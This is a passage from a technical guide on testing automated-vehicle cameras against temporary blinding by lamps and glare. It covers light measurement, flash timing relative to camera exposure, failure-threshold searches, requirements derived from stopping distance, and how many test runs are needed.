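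Warning lamps also send most of their light into a narrow beam, so the intensity I changes as the car approaches. *Visibility made easy and meeting the standard* (2013), an article in the trade magazine *The Municipal*, gives the test values for one class of amber light as 8,100 candela in the centre of the beam, 4,050 candela at 2.5 degrees above or below it, and 900 candela at 5 degrees.

Suppose such a lamp sits 1.2 metres higher than the camera and points straight along the road. At 27 metres, the camera is 2.5 degrees below the centre of the beam and receives about 5.4 lux. At 14 metres, it is 5 degrees below and receives about 4.7 lux. If the lamp's intensity were the same in both directions, halving the distance would have raised the illuminance to about 21 lux. A tester who calculates the lux from the candela figure on a data sheet could therefore be wrong by a factor of four or more.

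### What a lux reading leaves out

Two lamps that give the same illuminance at the lens can look different in the picture if their luminance differs. Luminance, in candela per square metre, describes how bright the lamp's surface is. If a 1,000-candela lamp has a face of 10 by 10 centimetres, its average luminance is 100,000 candela per square metre. A lamp with the same intensity and ten times the area has a tenth of the luminance. The small lamp is more likely to saturate the pixels that its image covers, while the large one covers more of the picture.

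Luminance stays the same as the car approaches, but the lamp's image grows, so the lamp's angular size as seen from the camera is also worth recording. A lamp face 10 centimetres wide spans about 0.1 degrees at 50 metres and 0.6 degrees at 10 metres.

The lamp's angle to the optical axis has a larger effect than the cosine in the formula accounts for, because it also determines where the lamp appears in the picture and where any flare falls. A test record should give the horizontal and vertical angles separately, along with the obstacle's position in the picture.

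The intensity of a light disturbance has to be judged against the surrounding light. Ten lux from a lamp adds a lot to the light on an unlit road but a negligible amount to daylight of 80,000 lux. Feldman and colleagues accounted for this by filming the same car ten times at 15-minute intervals as daylight faded, with a lux meter beside the scene. This method is inexpensive, but the direction and colour of the daylight change along with its strength. An ambient reading is also a poor measure of contrast, since a dark coat and a white van reflect different amounts of the same light. Luminance readings of the obstacle and the background behind it, taken with the test lamp off, give the contrast without the disturbance.

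A lamp's power in watts can't replace any of these readings. Domeke and colleagues describe ambient light by lamp power in watts in their simulation and in lux in their physical tests, and they do not treat the two as equivalent.

### Colour and infrared

Lux and candela weight each wavelength by the sensitivity of the human eye, which is greatest for green light and low for blue and deep red. A camera's sensitivity varies differently with wavelength. *Effects of Emergency Vehicle Lighting Characteristics on Driver Perception and Behavior* (Bullough, 2021) gives peak wavelengths of about 470 nanometres for blue warning LEDs and 590 for yellow ones. At those wavelengths, a blue lamp has to deliver about eight times as much radiant power as a yellow lamp to give the same lux reading. Lamps of different colours set to the same lux therefore affect the sensor differently.

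The tester needs the lamp's spectrum, which shows how its power is distributed across wavelengths. Matching lamps by eye doesn't help because, as Bullough notes, people often judge blue lights to be substantially brighter than yellow or white lights of the same luminous intensity.

Infrared light should be described by its spectrum and its irradiance, the power arriving on a surface in watts per square metre. Units for visible light, such as lux, are unsuitable because they are based on what people can see. A strong infrared lamp therefore measures close to zero lux, but it can still saturate a camera whose sensor responds to infrared and whose filter lets it through.

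### When a flash begins and ends

Several numbers describe the timing of a flashing light. The onset is when the light reaching the lens begins to increase, and the pulse width is how long one pulse lasts. The frequency, in hertz, is the number of pulses per second. For evenly spaced pulses, the duty cycle is the pulse width multiplied by the frequency, so a 1-millisecond pulse repeated 100 times a second has a duty cycle of 10%. The number of pulses and the total duration describe the whole event, and recovery time is measured from the end of the event.

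These terms are exact only if everyone agrees when a pulse starts. An LED reaches full brightness almost at once, but the light from a rotating beacon rises and falls gradually as its beam sweeps over the camera. The Bureau of Standards, Metrology and Inspection's *Special warning lamps for power-driven vehicles and their trailers* (2024), a draft Taiwanese standard that reproduces the United Nations' rules for warning lamps, defines pulses by their intensity relative to the peak. The "on" time is the period in which the intensity exceeds a tenth of its peak. The "off" time is the period in which it is below a hundredth of the peak and no more than 10 candela.

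Some of the cycle can fall between these thresholds. A lamp with a peak of 5,000 candela counts as on above 500 candela and as off below 10. At 400 candela it counts as neither, but it still produces 4 lux at a camera 10 metres away, which might be enough to disturb the picture on a dark road. A record of the whole waveform (the intensity plotted against time) is therefore better than just the on and off durations.

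Many emergency lights also emit pulses in groups. Bullough used a pattern typical of fire trucks: four 30-millisecond pulses with 20-millisecond gaps, then one 200-millisecond pulse, with the group repeated 75 times a minute. He compared it with a single 400-millisecond pulse repeated 60 times a minute. Both patterns keep the lamp on for 24 seconds of every minute, a duty cycle of 40%. They also have the same optical power, which is the luminous intensity summed over one minute, in candela-seconds per minute.

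A camera can respond to these patterns very differently. At 30 frames a second, the long pulse covers about 12 consecutive frames, while the short pulses and gaps can make neighbouring frames alternate between bright and dark. A rating under the UN rules would omit some of this detail because it is based only on the strongest flash in such a group, here the 200-millisecond pulse. The rules also treat pulses as one flash if their peaks are no more than 0.04 seconds apart. That is longer than the 0.033 seconds between two frames, so a single flash under the rules can contain a dark frame.

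Some flashing lamps do not switch off completely between flashes. Bullough also tested a "high-low" pattern, in which the intensity fell only to about 5% of its peak. A tester should record this lower level because it determines how much the camera can recover before the next flash.

### Instruments for short pulses

An ordinary lux meter averages over time, so its reading can be far below the peak of a flash. If a lamp gives 10 lux for 1 millisecond ten times a second, the average is only 0.1 lux. A steady lamp with the same reading would be a hundred times weaker than the peak of the pulses. Any comparison of steady and flashing light therefore has to state whether the average or the peak was the same.

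A photodiode with a fast recorder captures the light's waveform. Feldman and colleagues recorded the waveform as a voltage, which was enough to find the flash rate. To convert voltage to lux, the tester has to calibrate the photodiode against a known light. The camera under test is a poor substitute for the photodiode because a camera recording 24 frames a second cannot correctly measure flashing faster than 12 hertz.

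For very short flashes, it can be easier to measure the total light than the peak. Luminous exposure is illuminance multiplied by its duration, measured in lux seconds (TechnologyUK, *Luminous intensity and photometry*). Flash photometers measure it directly. *Photometric Calibrations* (Zong, Nadal and colleagues, 2018) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calibrates these photometers, as well as illuminance and luminance meters.

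### Realistic levels for emergency lights

Published limits are a starting point for choosing the lamp. The United Nations' *Uniform Provisions Concerning the Approval of Special Warning Lamps for Motor Vehicles* (2004) required two to four flashes a second, an "on" time of at most 40% of the cycle and an "off" time of at least 0.1 seconds. The version in the 2021 Taiwanese draft keeps these figures. The table shows its intensity limits along the beam's main direction, with the maximum converted to lux for a camera in that direction.

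| Type of lamp | Minimum for blue (candela) | Maximum (candela) | Maximum at 10 m (lux) | Maximum at 50 m (lux) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-round beacon, day | 120 | 1,700 | 17 | 0.68 |
| All-round beacon, night | 50 | 700 | 7 | 0.28 |
| Directional flasher, day | 200 | 3,000 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Directional flasher, night | 100 | 1,500 | 15 | 0.6 |

These limits apply to the "effective" intensity, which discounts short flashes because people see them as weaker. For a pulse that switches on and off sharply, the formula in the rules simplifies to:

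effective intensity = peak intensity × w / (w + 0.2 s)

where w is the pulse width in seconds. A 200-millisecond pulse has an effective intensity of half its peak. For a 30-millisecond pulse the share is only 13%, so a directional flasher at the night limit of 1,500 candela could have a peak of 11,500 candela. At 10 metres that is 115 lux, nearly eight times the figure in the table. A camera with a short exposure responds to the peak, so a tester who sets the lamp to the effective value would make the test too easy.

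American rules allow slower flashing than the UN rules. The US fire service standard permits 60 to 240 flashes a minute, or one to four a second, according to *NFPA 1900*, a page by the warning-light maker Federal Signal. The earlier minimum was 75 a minute. *KKK-A-1822 E*, a US ambulance specification, requires 75 to 125. The lamp Feldman and colleagues measured flashed about 1.3 times a second, which would be too slow for the UN rules but fits both American ranges.

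Bullough points out that the American standards set minimum intensities but no maximum, and that lamps have become brighter as LEDs have improved. The strongest test level therefore has to come from measurements of lamps in service. SAE's *Optical Warning Devices for Authorized Emergency, Maintenance, and Service Vehicles* (2007) makes this easier by replacing a limit on flash energy with requirements for optical power and peak intensity, since a camera test needs the peak value.

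None of these limits apply to headlights. A headlamp sends very different intensities towards the road surface and towards oncoming traffic, so the light level at the camera lens depends on the height of both vehicles, the slope of the road and whether the high beam is on. The practical way to choose a test level is to park the car with its headlights on and measure the lux at camera height at several distances. The sun produces about 100,000 lux, far more than any lamp in the table.

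### Does the pulse fall within the exposure?

A camera records only the light that arrives while its sensor is exposed. For a pulse of constant strength, the recorded amount is:

recorded light = illuminance during the pulse × time for which pulse and exposure overlap

If a 10-lux pulse of 1 millisecond falls entirely within an exposure, it adds 0.01 lux seconds. A steady lamp of 1 lux adds the same amount over a 10-millisecond exposure. If only half the pulse falls within the exposure, the amount halves, and if the pulse falls between two exposures, the camera does not record it. Domeke and colleagues apply the same relation separately to each successive exposure in their model of HDR cameras.

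A longer exposure is more likely to catch the pulse, but the pulse stands out less because the exposure also collects more light from the rest of the scene. In a 30-millisecond exposure, the pulse still adds 0.01 lux seconds, while the scene adds three times as much light as in a 10-millisecond exposure.

A camera that takes 30 frames a second with 10-millisecond exposures starts a new exposure every 33.3 milliseconds and collects no light for the 23.3 milliseconds between exposures. A single 1-millisecond pulse overlaps an exposure if it starts up to 1 millisecond before the exposure or at any time during it, a window of 11 milliseconds. If the pulse's phase (its timing relative to the camera's frames) is random, its chance of being captured by a given part of the sensor is 11 / 33.3, or about a third.

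If a tester fires one pulse and sees no effect, the pulse probably missed the exposure. With three pulses at random times, there is a 30% chance that all of them missed, and with ten, the chance is about 2%. If the camera provides a signal at the start of each frame, the tester can cover the whole frame in about 34 runs by making the delay before the pulse 1 millisecond longer on each run.

With a rolling shutter, these odds apply to each row of the picture. If the sensor takes 20 milliseconds to go from the top row to the bottom, the pulse reaches at least one row in 93% of cases, but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the row that shows the pedestrian's head. So even if the flash visibly whitened part of the picture, the run may not have tested the part that matters.

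Repeated pulses don't necessarily vary the phase, which is the timing of the pulse relative to the camera's exposure. If the light pulses exactly 30 times a second and the camera records exactly 30 frames a second, 300 frames capture the same phase 300 times. Many cameras sold as 30-frame-a-second models run at 29.97. The phase then drifts through a full cycle in about 33 seconds, so a ten-second recording covers less than a third of it. Recording the photodiode signal and the time of each frame on the same clock shows which phases a test has covered.

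### From flash rate to distance travelled

For slow flashes, the phase within a frame matters less than the number of frames each flash spoils. At 1.3 flashes a second, one cycle lasts 0.77 seconds. If the light blinds the camera for 40% of each cycle, each dropout lasts 0.31 seconds, or about nine frames at 30 frames a second. A car at 30 metres per second travels about nine metres in that time. The camera then has 0.46 seconds, or about 14 frames, before the next dropout.

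The 40% is an assumption about the camera and may differ from the lamp's duty cycle. If the lamp is on for 40% of the cycle and the camera needs another 0.1 seconds to recover, the dropout lasts 0.41 seconds and the distance increases to about 12 metres. A dim lamp with the same timing might cause no dropout at all.

Recovery matters even more at higher flash rates. At four flashes a second with the same duty cycle, each flash lasts only 0.1 seconds, or three frames. If recovery also takes 0.1 seconds, the camera is blind for 0.2 of every 0.25 seconds and has only one or two usable frames between flashes. If recovery takes 0.15 seconds or longer, the camera does not recover until the flashing stops. A test at only one flash rate would not show this change from brief interruptions to continuous blindness.

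### Measuring the effect on the picture

Besides the light itself, a tester can describe its effect on the image, such as the share of saturated pixels or the loss of contrast. This shows why a detector failed and lets the tester check that a lamp had the intended effect.

The share of saturated pixels is easy to calculate but can mislead if it is measured only over the whole frame. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high fills only 0.2% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image, so flare could hide the pedestrian completely while hardly changing the share for the frame. It is better to measure the share within the obstacle's outline as well.

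Veiling glare also reduces contrast, and the average brightness of the whole picture can't show by how much. Suppose the sensor gives a road a value of 40 and a pedestrian in dark clothes a value of 20, so the pedestrian is 50% darker. If glare adds 40 to both, the values become 80 and 60, and the pedestrian is only 25% darker. On one indoor camera, Domeke and colleagues found that brightness fell by only 4.6% while the contrast between target and background, relative to the image noise, fell by 48.8%.

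Image Engineering describes three measures specific to fast flicker. The last is the main flicker measure in IEEE P2020, an image quality standard for driver assistance cameras.

- The flicker modulation index compares the highest and lowest signal from the flickering light over a whole recording. It suits light that falls on the scene from outside the picture.
- The flicker detection index is the probability that a lamp in the picture stands out from its "off" level by more than a chosen threshold.
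- Modulation mitigation probability is the probability that the lamp's recorded signal lies within a chosen tolerance of the level it should have.

Suppose a lamp should have a signal of 100, with a tolerance of 10. If the signal lies between 90 and 110 in 850 of 1,000 frames, the modulation mitigation probability is 0.85. If the lamp is visible in 970 of those 1,000 frames, the detection index is 0.97. The camera then rarely loses the lamp but often shows it at the wrong brightness. Both results depend on the chosen threshold or tolerance and mean little without it.

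These flicker measures were designed for lamps that the camera needs to see, such as traffic lights and brake lights. A camera could reproduce a flashing lamp perfectly in every frame while glare from that lamp hid a person next to it. Even with a good flicker score, a camera used for obstacle detection still needs to be tested for other faults, such as glare.

Image measures also can't replace lux and hertz. They depend on the camera, its settings and even the dirt on the windscreen, so another laboratory can't work out from "5% of pixels saturated" which lamp to use or whether the condition could occur on a road. It is better to set up a test using measurements of the light and then use image measures to explain the result.

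### Searching for the level at which detection fails

A test at one fixed light level shows only whether the camera passes at that level. Of two cameras that pass at 10 lux, one may fail at 12 lux and the other at 200. A tester can find this difference by raising the level until detection fails.

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) added effects such as fog, darkness, excess brightness and sun flare to 100 images at strengths increasing from 0 to 100%. For each image, they recorded the lowest strength at which the detector gave a different class or put its box in a clearly different place. Averaged over the images and seven effects, this strength was 71.9% for Faster R-CNN and about 43% for the YOLO detectors. The percentages are settings in the editing software, so they can be used to rank detectors but do not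 correspond to lux values.

They tested the levels in order. A binary search is much faster. It starts in the middle of the range and moves to the lower half after a failure or the upper half after a success. With 64 levels, it needs about six tests instead of up to 64. It works only if the detector also fails at every level above the first failure, and Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether detectors behave this way.

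A stronger lamp may not always disturb a real camera more. It may cause the exposure control to shorten the exposure, which could make an obstacle visible again after a weaker lamp had hidden it. Distance can have a similar effect. Feldman and colleagues got better results at 10 metres than at 3 or 30.

A two-stage sweep is a reasonable compromise. The tester first doubles the illuminance at each step, for example from 0.5 to 64 lux in eight levels, and continues to the highest level even after a failure. If detection first fails at 16 lux, a finer search between 8 and 16 lux locates the boundary. Each level needs repeated runs at different phases, since one success may only mean that the pulse missed the exposure. If detection never fails, the result is "no failure up to 64 lux", which does not show that the camera is immune to brighter light.

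The boundary applies only to the conditions under which it was found, because it can shift with the ambient light, the flash pattern, and the obstacle's size and position. The tester has to record these conditions and repeat the search when they change. The table shows what to record and how to choose the levels.

| Parameter | Unit | Instrument | How to choose levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminous intensity towards the camera | candela | Photometer at a measured distance, at least 25 m away for UN warning lamps | Measured peaks of real lamps |
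| Illuminance at the lens | lux | Illuminance meter, or calibrated photodiode for pulses | Double at each step, then search finely around a failure |
| Luminance of lamp, obstacle and background | candela per square metre | Luminance meter | Dark and light obstacles against the same background |
| Ambient light | lux | Illuminance meter with the test lamp off | Unlit road, street lighting, dusk and daylight |
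| Colour | nanometres | Spectroradiometer | Each lamp colour in use |
| Irradiance of infrared sources | watts per square metre | Radiometer for the source's wavelengths | Sources likely on the road |
| Angle to the optical axis | degrees | Angle gauge, checked against the picture | Over the obstacle, beside it and just outside the picture |
| Apparent size of the lamp | degrees | Calculation from width and distance | Single lamp and full light bar |
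| Pulse width and waveform | milliseconds | Photodiode and fast recorder | Real flash patterns, including groups |
| Frequency | hertz | Photodiode and fast recorder | 1 to 4 for emergency lights, 90 and above for pulsed LEDs |
| Duty cycle | per cent | Calculation from the waveform | Values of real lamps, plus steady light for comparison |
| Phase | milliseconds from the start of the exposure | Photodiode and frame times on one clock | Even steps across a frame, or many random values |
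| Number of pulses and total duration | count, seconds | Photodiode and fast recorder | One pulse, then enough cycles for the exposure control to settle |
| Recovery time | seconds | Detection log on the same clock | A result of the test, measured after the last pulse |

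## What should a requirement for obstacle detection under temporary blinding say?

No test can show that a car fails the requirement "The system shall be robust to glare", because the wording doesn't specify the light, the obstacle or the distance. If a car detects a lorry 20 metres ahead when a weak lamp shines at the camera, but misses a pedestrian 80 metres away when the lamp is strong, the manufacturer can argue that the second test was unreasonable.

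Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, point out that without requirements, any behaviour is acceptable. They ask, for example, whether a detector has to find every object within sensor range or only those above a certain size in the image. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, recommend specifying a detection range for each driving scenario, with limits on uncertainty and timing. A requirement for temporary blinding must also describe the light and state what the car should do while its camera is blinded.

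### The parts of a testable requirement

The table sets out a requirement for an imaginary car on an unlit road, using example values. The next part derives the time limit.

| Part | Example | Loophole if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and distance | Stationary car in the lane, 100 m ahead | The tester can choose a large, close obstacle |
| Speed | Up to 25 m/s (90 km/h) | A slow car has time to recover from almost anything |
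| Light | Peaks of 1 to 115 lux at the lens, as one flash of up to 0.8 s or as 1 to 4 flashes a second | A lamp too weak to disturb the camera counts as a test |
| Longest dropout | Confirmed track within 1.2 s of the obstacle coming into range | A good average can hide a long gap |
| Recovery time | 0.4 s after the light ends | The camera may stay blind after a short flash |
| False detections | No braking in runs with the same light and no obstacle | A system that always reports an obstacle passes |
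| Response | Braking starts within 1.2 s of losing the view | The car may drive on blind |
| Confidence | Failure in at most 1% of runs, with 95% confidence | One lucky run is enough |

The upper light level is the peak that a flashing lamp at the UN night-time limit can produce 10 metres away with 30-millisecond pulses. A full specification would also include the lamp's position, colour and waveform, and the ambient light.

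The recovery time and the longest dropout in the requirement must be consistent, because a dropout lasts until the camera has recovered. If a flash hides the obstacle for 0.8 seconds and the camera needs another 0.4 seconds to recover, the dropout lasts 1.2 seconds. A low sun can stay in view for minutes, so specifying a recovery time doesn't help in that case. The system has to detect the obstacle through the glare or drive more slowly.

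Failing to detect an obstacle is not always dangerous. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) gives the example that missing a vehicle ahead may have no consequences if it is driving faster than the automated car. A requirement should therefore specify obstacles that the car would hit if it did not react. Otherwise, most of the misses counted in a test could be harmless ones, such as vehicles in the next lane.

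### How long can detection fail before the car can't stop?

The time limit follows from the distance the car needs to stop. Suppose the system would normally detect the obstacle at distance D. The car travels at speed v, needs a time t to process the detection and apply the brakes, and then slows at a constant rate a. The longest tolerable dropout is:

longest dropout = (D − v × t − v² / 2a) / v

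The second term is the distance covered during the system delay, and the third is the braking distance. The car can cover the rest of D without seeing the obstacle and still stop in time. The table uses a detection distance of 100 metres, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

| Speed | Delay distance | Braking distance | Spare distance | Longest dropout | Frames at 30 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
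| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 10 m | 33.3 m | 56.7 m | 2.8 s | 85 |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 12.5 m | 52.1 m | 35.4 m | 1.4 s | 42 |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 15 m | 75 m | 10 m | 0.33 s | 10 |

Raising the speed by 20%, from 25 to 30 m/s, shortens the tolerable dropout by about three quarters. Above about 31.8 m/s (114 km/h), the car can't stop in time even if it detects the obstacle at the full 100 metres. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses a similar spare distance, which it calls a buffer, and counts the distance estimates the system produces while the car crosses it.

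The calculation assumes that the obstacle is stationary, the road is dry, straight and level, and the car keeps its speed until the brakes act at full strength. It also assumes the worst timing, with the dropout starting just as the obstacle comes within 100 metres. It leaves no gap between the stopped car and the obstacle. A gap of four metres reduces the limits to 1.26 and 0.2 seconds, which is why the example requirement uses 1.2 seconds at 25 m/s.

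The braking rate affects the limit most. At 4 m/s², a plausible value for a wet road, the limit at 25 m/s falls from 1.4 to 0.37 seconds, and at 30 m/s the car can't stop in time even without blinding. One example in *MTBF Model for AVs* uses 8 m/s² after the same half-second delay, which would raise the limits to 1.9 seconds at 25 m/s and 0.96 seconds at 30 m/s. Two manufacturers could therefore derive very different limits for the same camera, so the requirement has to state the assumed braking rate.

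Exceeding the limit slightly is also less serious than exceeding it by a lot. If the car at 30 m/s loses the obstacle for a full second, it has only 55 metres left to brake and hits the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h). *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a measure that can grade such failures, the deceleration a car would need to avoid the collision after a missed detection. Here the car would need 8.2 m/s² instead of 6 m/s².

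### What should the car do when it can't see?

The car keeps moving while its camera is blinded, so the requirement should also set a deadline for the response. An obstacle may have come within 100 metres just as the camera lost its view. At 25 m/s, the car must start braking hard within 1.4 seconds of losing the view, even if it has not detected an obstacle. Braking gently at 2 m/s² would take 156 metres, which is too far to avoid that obstacle.

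But a car that brakes hard on a motorway whenever a lamp dazzles its camera endangers the traffic behind. Where glare is foreseeable, such as on a westbound road in the evening, it is better to require the car to slow down beforehand. If the camera can still detect obstacles reliably at 50 metres, the same formula gives a maximum speed of about 21.7 m/s (78 km/h), with no allowance for a further dropout.

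The requirement also has to define when the view counts as lost. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft, 2016) tests simple rules for the cameras of farm robots. One rule rejected a picture if it used less than 10% of the available brightness levels, and the robot's software could then stop the machine. The rules caught fully covered lenses but missed partly covered ones. The brightness rule could also miss a flare over a pedestrian, because the rest of the picture would still use many brightness levels.

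### Obstacles the system is already tracking

The limits above are for a system that has not yet found the obstacle when the light strikes. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works out how many misses a system can tolerate when it is already tracking the obstacle. The paper's example is a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The car uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, but the reasoning also applies to cameras.

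The car starts braking comfortably and has slowed to about 7.9 m/s when it is 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle. In the worst case, the system then loses the vehicle and the car accelerates at 3.02 m/s², as if the road were clear. After 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second, the car can no longer stop in time, even at its maximum braking rate of 2.86 m/s². The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times before a crash can result.

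*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the limits of nine and five misses for a detector that draws boxes on two-dimensional images. These counts carry over only if the frame rate, speed, braking and tracker stay the same. At 30 frames a second, 0.48 seconds is 15 frames instead of five, so it is safer to write the limit in seconds and convert it for each camera.

A requirement should cover both new and already tracked obstacles, with some test runs in which the light starts before the system has found the obstacle and others in which it starts afterward.

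### Why several short dropouts can be worse than one long one

Short gaps in detection are often harmless. In the car-following simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a vehicle could avoid a collision even with a low detection probability, as long as the gaps were short enough. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate only up to about 75% and then levelled off.

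Missed detections can add up, however, while a tracker is still confirming a new object. Suppose the tracker needs four consecutive detections, and the 0.5-second system delay includes the time these take. The car travels at 25 m/s and the camera records 30 frames a second. In the first run, a single flash causes 30 consecutive misses, a one-second dropout that starts when the obstacle comes within 100 metres. The car stops about 10 metres short of the obstacle.

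In the second run, a flashing light causes six dropouts of five frames each, with three clear frames between consecutive dropouts. The total is again 30 missed frames, and each dropout lasts only 0.17 seconds. But three clear frames are too few to confirm the obstacle, so the tracker cannot start a track until the last dropout ends, 1.5 seconds after the obstacle came into range. This exceeds the 1.4-second limit, and the car hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s (18 km/h).

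If a rule limited only the longest dropout, the second run would pass and the first might fail, so the example requirement sets a deadline for a confirmed track. Testers need to know how many detections the tracker requires to confirm a track, since a tracker that accepted three consecutive detections would have confirmed the obstacle after the first dropout.

### From a safety goal to a requirement for the detector

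The braking calculation applies to the whole car, but the team that trains the detector needs a target for its own component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used method for deriving one. Developers start with the hazards of the whole system and work out how the machine-learning component could contribute to them. They then write performance requirements, which set measurable targets such as identifying people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and robustness requirements, which define the input variations under which the component must still work.

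One of their robustness examples is that the component "shall perform as required in the defined range of lighting conditions". This requirement can be tested if the range is defined as a set of lux values, flash rates and angles, but if it is defined only as "day and night", the requirement is as vague as "robust to glare".

Hawkins and colleagues also note that testing the model alone can't fully cover targets for real-time behaviour. Recovery time, for example, depends on the exposure control and the tracker as well as the neural network, so testing the network on stored pictures can't show that the system recovers within 0.4 seconds.

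SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When its radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used the AMLAS method to write a complete safety case for this network. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

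Their requirements set numerical limits on errors. The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, must place those within 80 metres to within 50 centimetres, and may produce false detections in at most 0.1% of images. If a camera searched every frame at 30 frames a second, the last limit would still allow a false pedestrian every 33 seconds on average, so a continuously running system would need a stricter one.

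One requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, recorded at ten a second, the network misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. This is better than an average over single images, but it doesn't limit how long the failures last in the remaining 1%. The final test had about 152,000 overlapping sequences, so about 1,520 could fail. A one-second dropout makes 12 sequences fail, so the rule would allow more than 120 such dropouts.

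The exact limit also matters. With its full software, SMIRK missed the pedestrian at least twice in 2.3% of the sequences in the final test. This fails the written requirement, which allows 1%, but Borg and colleagues count it as a pass because their results table uses a limit of 3%.

Most of these misses came from a filter that rejects unusual pictures to prevent false braking. It increased the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Once the filter has rejected an object, the system ignores that object for the rest of the approach. This rule makes some sense in the simulator, where only one object appears at a time, but on a real road a single flash could make one picture look unusual and cause the system to ignore a pedestrian long after the light had gone. This fault would show up in a test of recovery time but not in a test on separate pictures.

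SMIRK's safety case doesn't cover blinding. Borg and colleagues deliberately limited the operational design domain to clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, and the simulated roads have no other traffic. The system can therefore meet its requirement to work in every situation in its domain without facing a low sun or an oncoming headlight.

### Adding duration to a list of camera conditions

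*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) argues that each performance requirement should include a bounded set of camera conditions, instead of leaving robustness to a separate requirement. For example, a detector might have to identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away under every condition in a numbered list.

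To create the list, experts identify what can degrade the camera, such as lens scratches, vibration or extreme temperature. They give each factor a few possible states, combine the states in a grid, and remove impossible combinations. Each remaining row becomes a condition in which the detector must work. The published example has 22 factors in five groups, whose grids have 252 rows in total. Every possible combination of one row from each group would give about 80 million conditions, and the researchers leave choosing the most important ones to future work.

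This grid has only two states for sensor saturation, normal and high, so a 30-millisecond flash and ten minutes of low sun fall into the same row, although a car can drive safely through only the flash. The grid also leaves out factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because they don't change the content of a picture, but for a moving car a dropped frame is also a missed detection.

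Adding time would require more states. For a car at 25 m/s, they could be:

- no saturation
- a single event that ends early enough for the system to recover within 1.2 seconds
- a longer single event
- steady saturation
- slow flashing, at one to four flashes a second
- fast pulsing, at 90 or more pulses a second

The environmental group combines saturation with three temperature states and two illumination states, so its grid would grow from 12 to 36 rows. The required performance would also change. In the second state, the system has to confirm the obstacle in time to brake. In the third and fourth, that may be impossible, so the requirement would have to specify a lower speed or a safe response. The boundary between a short and a long event also depends on speed, so the grid would need different values for a city shuttle and a motorway car.

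### Writing the limit so that software can check it

Engineers can translate a time limit into temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and let software check every frame of a recording. Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed a version for vehicle perception that can refer to an object's class, confidence score, position and time. "The obstacle is never missing for more than k frames" becomes:

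always (eventually, within the next k frames, the obstacle is detected)

For each frame being checked, the software looks for a detection in that frame or the k frames after it. If it finds none, the test fails. With k = 42, a run of 42 misses passes and a run of 43 fails. The recording has to continue for at least k frames after the last frame the tester wants to check.

The logic can express limits in seconds as well as in frames, which matters if the camera drops frames. A limit of 42 frames is 1.4 seconds at 30 frames a second, but 2.8 seconds if the camera delivers only every other frame while the light is on.

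Other rules by Hekmatnejad and colleagues cover partial failures. One requires a pedestrian detected with a score above 0.8 to keep a score above 0.7 for the next second. They also suggest relaxing a strict rule on object classes by requiring the correct class in at least four out of five frames.

A blind system can pass such rules if they apply only to objects that the detector has reported. When the researchers checked a short recording against the pedestrian rule, the recording passed because no pedestrian scored above 0.8. A camera blinded from the first frame would pass for the same reason. For a blinding test, "detected" has to mean that the system's output matches an obstacle whose true position the tester knows.

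Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built software that checks similar rules while the system is running. It took about half a millisecond per frame with ten objects in view. One rule requires every object that has a high score and is away from the edges of the picture to have been present in the previous frame. The rule can't check an obstacle that has disappeared, so it registers a violation only when the obstacle returns. It can therefore help find dropouts in a recording, but it detects them too late to help a driver.

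### Why average precision hides dropouts

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision, which combines precision (the share of reported objects that are real) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector reports) over a range of detection thresholds. The usual calculation treats each video frame as a separate picture, so the order of the misses does not affect the score.

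Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, note that a detector that finds an object in every other frame can get the same score as one that finds it only in the second half of its appearance. When they deleted the first five detections of each object from a detector's results, the mean average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, but their measure of the average delay before detection rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. At 30 frames a second, the extra delay is 0.16 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 25 m/s travels four metres.

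Their delay measure is better suited to driving, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a system passes a blinding test either. It is an average, and it counts any delay of more than 30 frames as 30, so at 30 frames a second, a five-second delay counts the same as a one-second delay. The test needs to compare the delay in each run with the limit for that speed.

### How many runs are enough?

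Suppose a system passes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1% or higher, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

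A failure doesn't have to end the test, but the tester needs more runs to support the same claim.

| Failures | Runs needed to show a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

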